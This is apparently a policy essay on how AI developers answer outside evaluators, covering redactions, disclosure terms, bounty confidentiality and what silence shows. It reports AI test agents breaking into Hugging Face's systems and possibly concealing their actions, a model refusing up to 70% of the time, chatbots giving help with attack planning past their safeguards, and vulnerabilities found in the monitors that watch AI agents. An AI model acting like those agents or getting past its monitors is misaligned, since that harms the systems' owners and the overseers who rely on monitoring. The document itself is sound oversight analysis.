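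SpaceXAI said it had improved every layer of its technology, including its training and moderation. It explained Grok's failure by saying that GAO had used paid accounts based in the US, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign ones and moderates differently. GAO's result for Grok may therefore not apply to other accounts. But SpaceXAI did not dispute the failure, and anyone planning an attack in the US could presumably pay for a subscription.

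Anthropic said it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any one of them can fail. It criticised GAO's method in more detail than Google or SpaceXAI did. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic also asked for any further detail GAO could share "so that we can reproduce the results". A developer that can't reproduce a finding can comment on little except the method. GAO had good reason to keep its prompts from the public, but much less reason to keep them from the company whose model had answered them.

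OpenAI's letter came closest to a reply that outsiders could check. The company reviewed 325 responses, said three fell short of its policies, and reran the underlying requests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

GAO made no recommendations because it was reviewing private products rather than a federal programme. This left the companies with nothing specific to accept or reject, which probably encouraged them to write about their general commitment to safety. GAO could instead have asked them questions they were much better placed to answer. For example, IBTimes UK reports that two platforms removed parts of the investigators' chat histories and that GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault.

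### Which objections limit the finding

| Objection | Main source | GAO's response |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison with ordinary web searches | Anthropic | Conceded that a controlled comparison would be useful, but called measuring any speed advantage out of scope |
| Too few trials, and different scenarios for different platforms | Anthropic | Conceded that the results lack statistical significance and cannot rank the platforms |
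| Unclear what ChatGPT contributed and what came from elsewhere | OpenAI | Pointed to its account of its methods, and maintained that ChatGPT had provided usable information |
| Newer models refuse more | OpenAI | Accepted that the tests captured one point in time, but did not verify OpenAI's rerun |

The most serious flaw is that GAO did not test how much a chatbot helps compared with a search engine. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, so the danger lies mainly in how much time or skill a chatbot saves. Yet GAO wrote in its public summary that the platforms produced viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", even though it told Anthropic that measuring speed was outside its scope. It should have removed the comparison with "weeks or months" or labelled it an estimate. To support it, GAO could have given the same task to two groups of similar people, one with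 a chatbot and one with only a search engine, and had experts grade the results without knowing which group produced them.

But GAO didn't need a comparison to show that the safeguards failed, because the investigators got the kind of help the companies had built the safeguards to stop.

The number of trials matters for estimating how often the safeguards fail. GAO ran one test on each platform. A method that works only 5% of the time could still succeed on its first attempt, so one success is weak evidence of the failure rate. It does show that success is possible, and an attacker can keep trying. The small number of trials also rules out calling one chatbot safer than another. Conceding this did little to weaken GAO's findings, because it had already hidden the names and never claimed to rank the platforms.

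OpenAI's question about who contributed what is harder to dismiss. MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. A novice might have got less from the same chatbot. Kevin Walsh of GAO told an interviewer that one company had reviewed more than 300 of the agency's prompts and classed about a third of the responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as attempts to steer the user towards something safer. He did not name the company, but it was probably OpenAI. He said GAO still got what it was after.

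Both sides have a point. If only three of ChatGPT's 325 responses broke OpenAI's rules, the rate was under 1%, but those three could have been the ones an attacker needed. Much of the plan may also have come from the investigators, or from answers OpenAI considers acceptable on their own. GAO could have settled most of this dispute without publishing anything dangerous by counting how many parts of each plan came from the chatbot, from other sources and from its own staff.

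OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives, and refused the requests behind the three bad responses. However, rerunning old prompts is an easier test than the original, in which GAO's investigators could change their approach after each refusal. The newer model is a reason to test again, but it doesn't change what GAO found, because people were using the older models when GAO tested them.

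An OpenAI spokesperson made the same argument to the press, saying that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT months earlier, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). The longest wait was between the tests in spring and the letters, which Scripps News dates to October, so the comment stage was not the main cause of the delay. GAO finished the report on October 16, so it dealt with the letters in about two weeks at most. The report then stayed private for another 33 days, probably mostly because GAO lets the member of Congress who requested a report hold it for up to 30 days.

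### Contesting a score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities launched in 2023, scores AI developers on how much they disclose. For the first edition, the team checked ten companies against 100 yes-or-no indicators, using only public information. The team then sent each company its scores and invited the company to contest them.

Eight of the ten companies contested scores, about nine each on average, but the average result rose by little more than one point out of 100. Such a small change could mean that the scoring team had been careful or that it was reluctant to admit mistakes. The team published its reasons for each score, so outsiders can at least judge individual indicators for themselves.

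Yes-or-no indicators make rebuttals much easier to handle. A company that thinks it deserved a point can link to the page where it disclosed the information for the team to read. A company has nothing so definite to contest in GAO's phrase "largely viable."

In 2023 the team scored every company it had chosen, whether or not the company cooperated. In 2024 it asked 19 developers to submit their own transparency reports and scored only the 14 that agreed. The reports disclosed new information on about 17 indicators per company, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. But under the new approach, a company could avoid a bad score by declining to take part.

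In 2025 the team again scored companies that didn't submit a report, by compiling one from what each company had published. The average fell to about 40, though the team had also changed the indicators and the set of companies. This is fair to a company that stays out of a transparency index, because it loses points only for what it hasn't disclosed. An evaluator measuring safety can't do the same, because a company's refusal to cooperate doesn't show how its model behaves.

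### When two developers test each other

In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Each company used the other's developer API, with some external safeguards relaxed. Each could therefore see how the other's models answered, but did not get the access to training data or internal records that an auditor would want.

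The companies published their results on the same day in August. Neither report included a point-by-point reply from the other company. OpenAI mainly responded that it had since released a better model, GPT-5. It later gave GAO the same kind of answer.

To its credit, Anthropic acknowledged that its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks that used external tools. But OpenAI knew its own models better and might have found other problems. A published reply would also have let Anthropic respond to OpenAI's finding that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time in tests of whether models make things up. OpenAI saw this as a serious loss of usefulness. Anthropic could have accepted the figure but argued that refusing is better than inventing an answer.

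The results don't suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI went easy on each other. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with dangerous requests with little resistance, and OpenAI reported that Claude was more prone to some jailbreaks than OpenAI's models. Anthropic also found o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, which a company trying to embarrass a rival would have been unlikely to publish. Still, each company had some leverage because the other knew it was being written about at the same time. An outside evaluator has no such leverage over a developer, so it needs written rules.

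### How a right of reply causes delay

British public inquiries usually warn people before criticising them in a report. Lawyers call this Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who went to court in the early 1970s over government inspectors' investigation of his company Pergamon Press. The Court of Appeal held that the inspectors had to treat witnesses fairly and give them an outline of the case against them, but did not have to disclose their tentative conclusions. Many inquiries did more than the court required. Since 2006, the rules for statutory inquiries have barred the chair from publishing any explicit or significant criticism of a person unless that person has had a warning letter and a reasonable opportunity to respond.

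The official inquiry into the Iraq war is the best-known example of how this step can delay a report. The inquiry held its last public hearings in February 2011 and published its report in July 2016. In January 2015 its chairman, Sir John Chilcot, said that people were being given the chance to respond to provisional criticisms, a stage known as Maxwellisation. The inquiry was still waiting for the last responses in late August, so this stage took at least seven months. Years of argument with the government over which secret documents the inquiry could publish also delayed the report.

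A similar delay held up the regulators' report on the bank HBOS, which appeared in November 2015, seven years after the bank failed. The House of Commons Treasury Committee then asked barristers led by Andrew Green to review the practice. They concluded in 2016 that fairness does not always require a separate round of warnings, for instance when a person has already had a proper chance to answer the criticism. In 2014 a House of Lords committee had proposed letting the chair decide when fairness required warning letters, instead of making them compulsory. Other remedies are setting firm deadlines, sending short extracts instead of whole drafts, and putting criticisms to people while the inquiry is still taking evidence.

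All of these would work for AI, where delay does more harm. By the time OpenAI answered GAO, it had moved from the GPT-5 series to GPT-6, so a seven-month comment period could easily outlast the model being evaluated. The most useful remedy is to raise criticisms early, so that the final draft contains fewer surprises. METR did this when it checked its assumptions with Anthropic during the pilot review. The developer should get a second round of comment only if the evaluator adds a new criticism.

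If an evaluator's draft blames a named employee, that employee should have a chance to reply separately from the company. Someone criticised in an inquiry may lose their career over it, and deserves more patience than a company with a communications department.

### Keeping the auditor independent

Brundage and colleagues propose something close to this procedure for full audits. The company could correct errors, respond to preliminary conclusions, and supply evidence the auditors had missed. If the final record included the company's objections, it would also show how the auditors had dealt with them. Unresolved disputes would go to arbitration or a similar process, which should not significantly delay the audit.

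They don't say how many days any of this should take. Without a limit, a company could use arbitration as a new way to stall. A better default would be for the auditor to publish on schedule, mark the disputed point as unresolved, and amend the report if the arbitrator finds for the company. A dispute about dangerous information would have to be an exception, since nobody can withdraw that information once it is public.

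A company has less need to dispute an audit's findings if it chose the auditor for being lenient. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. They would also ban fees that depend on the result, keep audits strictly separate from consulting work, and have audit firms avoid relying too heavily on one client. Other professions often set the threshold for such reliance at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but they think AI auditing may need a higher one because there are so few large developers to audit.

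They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They would let a developer's recent employees work on a narrow technical part of an audit, though not lead it, because experts are scarce. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for favourable terms.

None of this removes the basic problem that the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for the companies in the White House accord to hire theirs.

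## Deciding what is published and what is redacted

Even an auditor that the developer neither chose nor paid would have to leave some things out of its report, such as a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon or the names of employees who spoke in confidence. But a contract that lets a developer remove dangerous passages usually lets it remove embarrassing ones too, and readers can't tell from the gap which kind was removed.

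### Good reasons to withhold, and a bad one

A developer can have four good reasons to withhold part of a report from the public. The text may contain dangerous detail, describe a flaw that attackers could still use, reveal a trade secret, or identify a private person. Avoiding embarrassment is a bad reason, and a developer with that motive will usually cite one of the other four instead.

| Reason | Test | Least restrictive remedy |
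|---|---|---|
| Dangerous detail | Would the passage help someone do serious harm that they couldn't easily do without it? | Publish a summary and give the full text only to government |
| Unfixed flaw | Does the flaw still work, and has the developer set a date for fixing it? | Delay publication until the fix or a set date, whichever comes first |
| Trade secret | Would a competent rival learn something useful that it doesn't already know? | Publish a summary, or a range instead of the exact figure |
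| Personal data | Could a reader identify someone who has no public responsibility for the matter? | Remove the identifying details and publish the rest |
| Embarrassment | Would the developer have published the same kind of detail if it were flattering? | None: publish it |

GAO handled dangerous detail sensibly in its chatbot report. It withheld the prompts, which others could have reused, but disclosed that the safeguards on all four platforms had failed, a finding of little use to an attacker.

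If a developer delays publishing a finding because the flaw is unfixed, the delay needs an end date. Otherwise, the developer can keep the finding secret by never fixing the flaw.

Redactions to protect trade secrets are the hardest to judge, because the developer knows best how much a rival would learn and has the most to gain from exaggerating it. Outsiders can check whether a competitor has already published the same kind of detail, as the large developers had done for many details of their biological and chemical tests. They can also ask whether a vaguer figure would do. If a report says that a model took two to four times as much computing power to train as its predecessor, readers can follow the argument, and rivals probably learn little that they hadn't guessed.

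Personal data is easier to deal with, but removing names may not be enough. Anthropic surveyed only 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, so a job title attached to a quotation could have identified the person quoted.

As an example of the embarrassment test, suppose a developer runs ten safety tests, lets the evaluator publish the eight good scores, and redacts the two bad ones as trade secrets. If the eight scores revealed no trade secrets to rivals, the other two almost certainly wouldn't either.

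METR has used a similar approach. In its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR checked whether redactions were marked in the text and publicly explained. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6, from which Anthropic had removed five passages, it considered whether the stated reasons held up, whether the labels described the missing text accurately, and whether the downsides of publishing would outweigh the value to the public. The accuracy of the labels is easy to overlook, but a label such as "details of security measures" is worse than no label if the missing text is about something else.

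### How METR's terms have changed

METR has worked with the large developers for longer than most evaluators, and its published terms show how much control the developers have given up. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, which METR did not want people to call an audit, took place entirely under confidentiality agreements. METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

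By 2025 METR was publishing its results, but OpenAI could still block publication. In its report on the model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. Lawyers can judge whether a passage is confidential, but it is harder to see why communications staff, whose job is to protect the company's reputation, should have been involved.

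OpenAI doesn't seem to have used this power heavily. In reply to a comment about the earlier report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions: some details and wording of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions.

The checklist mattered, though, because METR's conclusions partly rested on it. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR published summaries of OpenAI's assurances and said it had not verified them. One assurance was meant to support the assumptions behind METR's forecast of how capable OpenAI's models might soon become. METR disclosed only that OpenAI had shared confidential information related to those assumptions, so readers have to trust METR's judgment that the information helped.

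The *Frontier Risk Report* was a clear step forward. METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. It sent them a draft one week before publication and made minor edits after reading their comments.

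Each company could also redact or anonymise non-public information about itself, and could withdraw silently at any point before it approved any such information for publication. Because METR wrote the private reports first, a company could apparently have read an unflattering one and withdrawn without the public learning that it had taken part.

In October Anthropic gave METR employee-level access. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices, and its redactions must be narrowly defined. METR can dispute redactions in public but may not reveal what was redacted. Customer data, legally privileged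 information and the design of the models remain off limits.

| Work | What the developer could do | What METR could tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| Early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude | Keep everything confidential | Nothing about its findings without permission |
| Reports on OpenAI models, 2025 | Approve or block the text | That OpenAI had this power |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, early 2026 | Redact its own information, or leave silently | Its conclusions, and whether important information was missing |
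| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Limit the questions, and redact non-public information | The scope and terms, and whether important information was missing |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Its main conclusions about risk, and how far they depended on missing evidence |
| Employee-level access at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Require narrow redactions | Its findings, and whether it thinks a redaction was justified |

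The trend is encouraging, but METR is an unusually well-placed evaluator. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report and still needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic has said only that it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

### What a redaction statement tells readers

METR puts a *redaction statement* at the top of such reports to tell readers whether anything important is missing. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, it wrote that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted information important to METR's conclusions.

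METR's statement is useful because readers can't judge a missing passage, but METR has read it and would risk its reputation by misdescribing it. The statement also discourages a developer from removing something important, because METR would then have to say so.

However, METR decides what counts as important, and it admits that this judgement was subjective. The *Frontier Risk Report* omits several interesting details that supported METR's key claims, and their removal didn't trigger a warning. Leaving out one supporting example may not change a conclusion that rests on ten, but it leaves readers with less to check. If a company removed six of the ten, an evaluator that had seen them all could still truthfully say that its conclusion hadn't changed.

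The statement also covers only information that the developer gave METR and then removed, not evidence that METR never saw. It doesn't establish whether a developer's own report is complete, either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not assess whether Anthropic should have included evidence that it had left out.

An evaluator can also censor itself. METR says it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says it depends on good working relationships with them, and that this affected its judgement calls and its decision to offer the silent exit. A commenter on the post wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

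Dropping a weak claim is ordinary good editing, and METR stands by its conclusions. But readers can't learn from a redaction statement about claims that were never written. METR deserves credit for disclosing this pressure, which few evaluators do. It wants clearer standards next time for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic was a much harder test of the redaction statement. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

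Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR explained in its redaction statement, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, that it couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they protected. It instead included a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and couldn't discuss.

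METR could still publish its central estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. KSL reports that METR couldn't publish its more detailed estimates of the acceleration in full.

Redactions matter most where METR was least sure of its conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. But METR's understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work, and it has no confidence in that conclusion. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles. Outside experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently. METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations,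 and that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish said Anthropic's reason was that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He added that speeding them up would worsen the risks that worried METR, and that Anthropic was still weighing the decision.

His explanation combines two of the legitimate reasons, commercial and safety, and both are plausible here. A method for speeding up AI research is about as valuable a trade secret as an AI company could have, and spreading it could be dangerous. But because both reasons favor withholding the method, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have accepted any commercial cost to let people check METR's work.

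Embarrassment seems a less likely motive. While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR was able to publish its view that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But this is weak evidence about Anthropic's attitude, because METR's contractual right to publish its main conclusions about risk would probably have protected this one even if Anthropic had objected.

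Even if every redaction was justified, Anthropic could have restricted the evidence less. Its stated concern was competitors, which doesn't explain why a government body or a second evaluator couldn't see the evidence in confidence and report whether it agreed with METR. Anthropic could also restore a redacted passage later, since a technique that would help a rival in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year after that.

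### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to examine the agents' behavior. They agreed terms on 29 July and published four weeks later, on 26 August, which is fast for this kind of investigation.

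METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions in scope, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had misbehaved in related ways since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

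Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were any good. The team also could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern.

The day before the agreement, METR had published its view of what a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would work. They would need to run every model involved. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

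OpenAI let the team describe the scope and terms of the work but could redact any other non-public information. The team's private report quoted over 100 snippets of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30 for intellectual property reasons. The team paraphrased others, using curly brackets to distinguish the paraphrases from direct quotes.

Marked paraphrases are a good alternative to deletion. A limit on the number of quotations is harder to justify, because whether a quotation reveals a secret depends on its content. Perhaps the two sides agreed on a round number to avoid arguing over each quotation.

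OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the team made corrections as well as edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Developers are entitled to have factual errors corrected, but the evaluator should decide emphasis and tone. The changes may all have been improvements, but readers can't tell because the report doesn't list them. GAO would have to list any significant changes to its findings.

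OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* called the forthcoming METR and Redwood report "independent". Some critics rejected the word. They said that OpenAI had chosen the questions, controlled the text and could decline to invite METR next time, while taking credit for outside scrutiny. Others complained that a team of three was too small and couldn't run the model responsible for most of the activity. The team also relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and that model had taken part in the incident.

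Defenders of the arrangement replied that OpenAI had been more generous than the original terms required. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice, for six days in total. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. When the team pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a much broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300. The team interviewed nine researchers and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, and METR took no payment. OpenAI said that it had shut its own researchers out of the missing model too.

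In a footnote about its independence, METR said it knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This influenced how it drafted and redacted the report, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

"Independent" seems a fair description of how the team reached its answers, but not of how the two sides settled the questions. OpenAI added only one question, and the other six closely resemble ones that METR had proposed. OpenAI influenced the scope mostly by leaving questions out. A redaction statement doesn't cover those omissions, because the team had no answers to redact. The critics were therefore right to pay as much attention to the scope as to the redactions, and they could do so only because OpenAI had let METR publish the scope in full.

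### Bounty contracts with no end date

People who report jailbreaks through a bounty programme often have less freedom to publish than METR. The bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic run for weapons-related jailbreaks are stricter than their ordinary security programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's terms, which bar participants from disclosing vulnerabilities, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

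Keeping a jailbreak secret while it still works protects the public. Even after the developer has fixed it, the exact prompts may still be dangerous, since a small change could make them work again or they might work on a competitor's model. But the public could then safely learn, for example, that a researcher got past the safeguards in March and that the company took until June to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that by keeping this information secret too, confidentiality agreements protect developers' reputations more than the public.

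It is also unclear whether participants may warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some researchers refuse to sign. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for its model GPT-5.5, people on the forum Hacker News objected that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their submissions. Others publish their jailbreaks on social media instead, which the agreements are supposed to prevent.

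Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose three exceptions. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, notify government institutions, and report a jailbreak to every developer whose models it affects. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already lets researchers publish and warn other developers.

A fourth exception would cover rejected reports. If a developer decides that a finding isn't a real vulnerability, it can hardly claim that the finding is too dangerous to discuss. Confidentiality should end, unless the developer rejected the report only as a duplicate. This would also make developers think harder before grading a serious jailbreak as trivial.

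### A government report that never appeared

Giving a finding only to government works as a remedy if officials act on it. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Arlington, Virginia. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, organised the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The systems included Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's video-avatar generator, and company representatives attended.

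The researchers found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards, but NIST never published the completed report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites a WIRED report in which several people familiar with the matter said officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had also been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the motive remains unconfirmed.

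Even if some of the 139 methods were too dangerous to print, that can't explain why the whole report stayed private. The researchers had also tested NIST's own framework for managing AI risks and found some of its categories too vague to use. Publishing that finding would have helped anyone trying to apply the framework and been of little use to attackers.

The following July, the administration published an AI action plan that called for the same kind of testing. Agencies and companies that followed the plan could have learned from an exercise the government had already run.

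A developer that gives a government agency the full version of a finding should agree with the agency on a date for a public summary. The evaluator should keep the right to publish that summary if the agency misses the date.

### Twelve months to fix it

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) rewards accounting firms for fixing problems by keeping some of its criticisms private. The board, which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It publishes the failures it finds in particular audits, without naming the clients. At first, it keeps private any criticisms of the firm's quality controls, the systems that should have prevented those failures. If the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months, these criticisms stay private permanently. Otherwise, the board publishes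 them.

The PCAOB does carry out this threat, though it can take years. In October 2011 it published the criticisms from a May 2008 inspection report of the quality controls at Deloitte, one of the four largest audit firms.

For an AI developer, such a rule would be much better than a contract that keeps findings secret whether or not the company fixes them. It would give the company a reason to fix problems and be open with inspectors, since the problems it admits to won't be publicized if it repairs them. The rule would particularly suit weaknesses in a developer's internal systems. In 2026, METR's staff spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and, with Redwood, another three weeks testing OpenAI's. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Publishing the details could help an attacker or a misbehaving agent, and most readers only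 need to know that someone found the problems and the company fixed them.

The rule would work badly for a published safety claim. In May 2026, METR criticised the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. If Anthropic had been able to keep the criticism private for 12 months, readers would have kept relying on the weak argument until May 2027, long after the August 2026 report had replaced it. The PCAOB doesn't give firms this protection for failures in particular audits, presumably because investors have already relied on those audits.

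Twelve months is also too long for AI because the developer may have replaced the model by then. Ninety days would be closer to the practice in software security. Someone other than the developer has to decide whether the repair is good enough. The PCAOB can do this because it has legal powers and inspects the largest firms every year. No AI regulator in the United States does the same, so for now the evaluator who found the problem would have to test the repair.

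Under the rule, the public never learns what was wrong with an accounting firm's quality controls if the firm fixes them in time. An AI version shouldn't copy this, however long its deadline. Flaws in AI models often recur in competitors' models and in later versions, so other people need at least a general description. An AI version should keep the details confidential after a repair but still publish a line stating the type of problem, the date of the report and the date of the fix.

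### Model disclosure terms

Developers have already accepted several of these terms. Four companies took part in the *Frontier Risk Report* without a right to approve it, Anthropic lets METR dispute redactions publicly, and OpenAI let METR publish the scope of the Hugging Face work. Developers would probably most resist the expiry dates, the second reader and the end of the silent exit. METR offered the silent exit to get a first pilot started, and a company that has never given an evaluator access may still insist on it, though companies that have already been through the process need it less.

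1. **Scope.** The evaluator publishes the questions it agreed to investigate, the questions the developer refused, the access it had, and any money or free services it received.
2. **Conclusions.** The evaluator publishes its conclusions about risk without the developer's approval.
3. **Draft.** The developer receives the draft ten business days before publication and may correct facts. The evaluator lists every significant change it makes as a result, including changes of emphasis.
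4. **Grounds.** The developer may remove a passage only if it contains dangerous detail, describes an unfixed flaw, reveals a trade secret or identifies a private person. It gives the evaluator a written reason for each passage.
5. **Substitutes.** Before removing anything, the two sides try a summary, a paraphrase or a range. The evaluator marks any substitute as such.
6. **Labels.** The evaluator marks each gap and states the reason for it. If a label would itself reveal the secret, the evaluator includes the gap in a published total instead.
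7. **Expiry.** A redaction for an unfixed flaw ends with the fix or after 90 days, though the exact method stays private if it is still dangerous. A trade secret redaction ends after 12 months unless the developer gives a fresh reason. The two sides review dangerous details once a year.
8. **Second reader.** If a missing passage mattered to a conclusion, the developer shows it in confidence to a government body or another evaluator within 30 days. The second reader publishes whether it agrees with the conclusion.
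9. **Redaction statement.** At the top of the report, the evaluator states how many passages the developer removed and on what grounds, whether any of them mattered to the conclusions, and which redactions it disputes.
10. **Exit.** Either side may leave at any time. If the developer leaves after sharing non-public information, the evaluator may publish the fact and the date, but none of the information.
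11. **Bounties.** A participant may warn governments and other affected developers immediately, and may describe a flaw in general terms after the fix or after 90 days. If the developer rejects a report for any reason except duplication, the participant may publish the same general description at once.

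## Judging what silence shows

Even with good disclosure terms, some developers will walk out of a review, miss a deadline or never answer. Critics often treat that as an admission, but developers also leave plenty of worthless reports unanswered. How much silence should count as evidence depends mainly on how easily the developer could have responded.

A developer is silent about a challenge if it never addresses the point at issue. Automated replies and statements about how seriously the company takes safety both count as silence. A developer that writes "We dispute this but can't discuss the evidence" has not been silent, because it has taken a position that others may later show to be false.

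### How far silence should change a reader's mind

Silence supports a challenge only so far as the developer would be likelier to stay silent if the challenge were right than if it were wrong. The arithmetic is simplest in odds. A 20% chance of being right is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A reader then takes the silence into account by multiplying:

odds after silence = odds before × (chance of silence if the challenge is right ÷ chance of silence if it is wrong)

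Suppose a reader thinks a challenge has a 20% chance of being right, and the challenger emailed a general address without setting a deadline. Staff could easily overlook the email whatever its merits, so the chance of silence might be 60% if the challenge is right and 40% if it is wrong. Silence is then 1.5 times as likely if the challenge is right, which raises the odds that it is right from 0.25 to 0.375 and the probability from 20% to about 27%.

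Suppose the challenger sent formal notice to a named person, set a deadline and let the developer decline by ticking a box marked "disputed". A developer with a good answer would have little reason to ignore the notice. If the chance of silence is 0.5 for a developer without a good answer and 0.1 for a developer with one, the ratio is 5. Silence then raises the odds that the developer has no good answer from 0.25 to 1.25, and the probability from 20% to about 56%.

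The same sums are easier to picture with 100 such challenges, of which 20 are right and 80 are wrong.

| | No channel or deadline | Notice, a deadline and a cheap way to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Right challenges that get no answer | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Wrong challenges that get no answer | 32 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Chance that an unanswered challenge is right | 12 in 44, or 27% | 10 in 18, or 56% |
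| Chance that an answered challenge is right | 8 in 56, or 14% | 10 in 82, or 12% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. In this example, the procedure barely changes how often developers ignore correct challenges. It makes silence informative because it gives developers an easy way to answer mistaken challenges, and most then do. A critic who wants silence to count as evidence should therefore make answering as easy as possible.

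Even a 56% probability justifies a retest rather than a verdict. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. If the reader had given the challenge only a 5% chance of being right, silence after formal notice would raise that to 21%. Silence adds little when other evidence is already strong. If Barton-Cooper's screenshots had already made a reader 90% sure of the flaw in xAI's model, xAI's failure to answer an emailed report would raise that to only about 93%.

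Readers also shouldn't count repeated silences as separate evidence when one cause explains them all. If someone emails an unread inbox five times, the last four silences add nothing to the first. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each one would wrongly raise a 20% chance to about 65%.

If a company never answers anyone, it is equally likely to be silent whether a challenge is right or wrong. The ratio is then 1, and a reader learns nothing about the flaw from the silence, though they learn a good deal about the company. Companies' responses to journalists are often almost as uninformative. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) covered a critical study of eight AI companies, six did not immediately respond, and xAI sent an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy media lies." These reactions don't help a reader judge whether the study was right.

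Fear of liability can have a similar effect, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect it keeps some developers quiet. A cautious lawyer might tell a company to answer nobody, which would make its silence less informative. The company is probably more likely to follow that advice when it knows that a report is right, so the ratio would fall towards 1 but stay above it.

Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether a company was silent. METR let companies leave its 2026 pilot without public notice, so a company's absence from the report is not evidence of anything.

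### The argument that silence unravels

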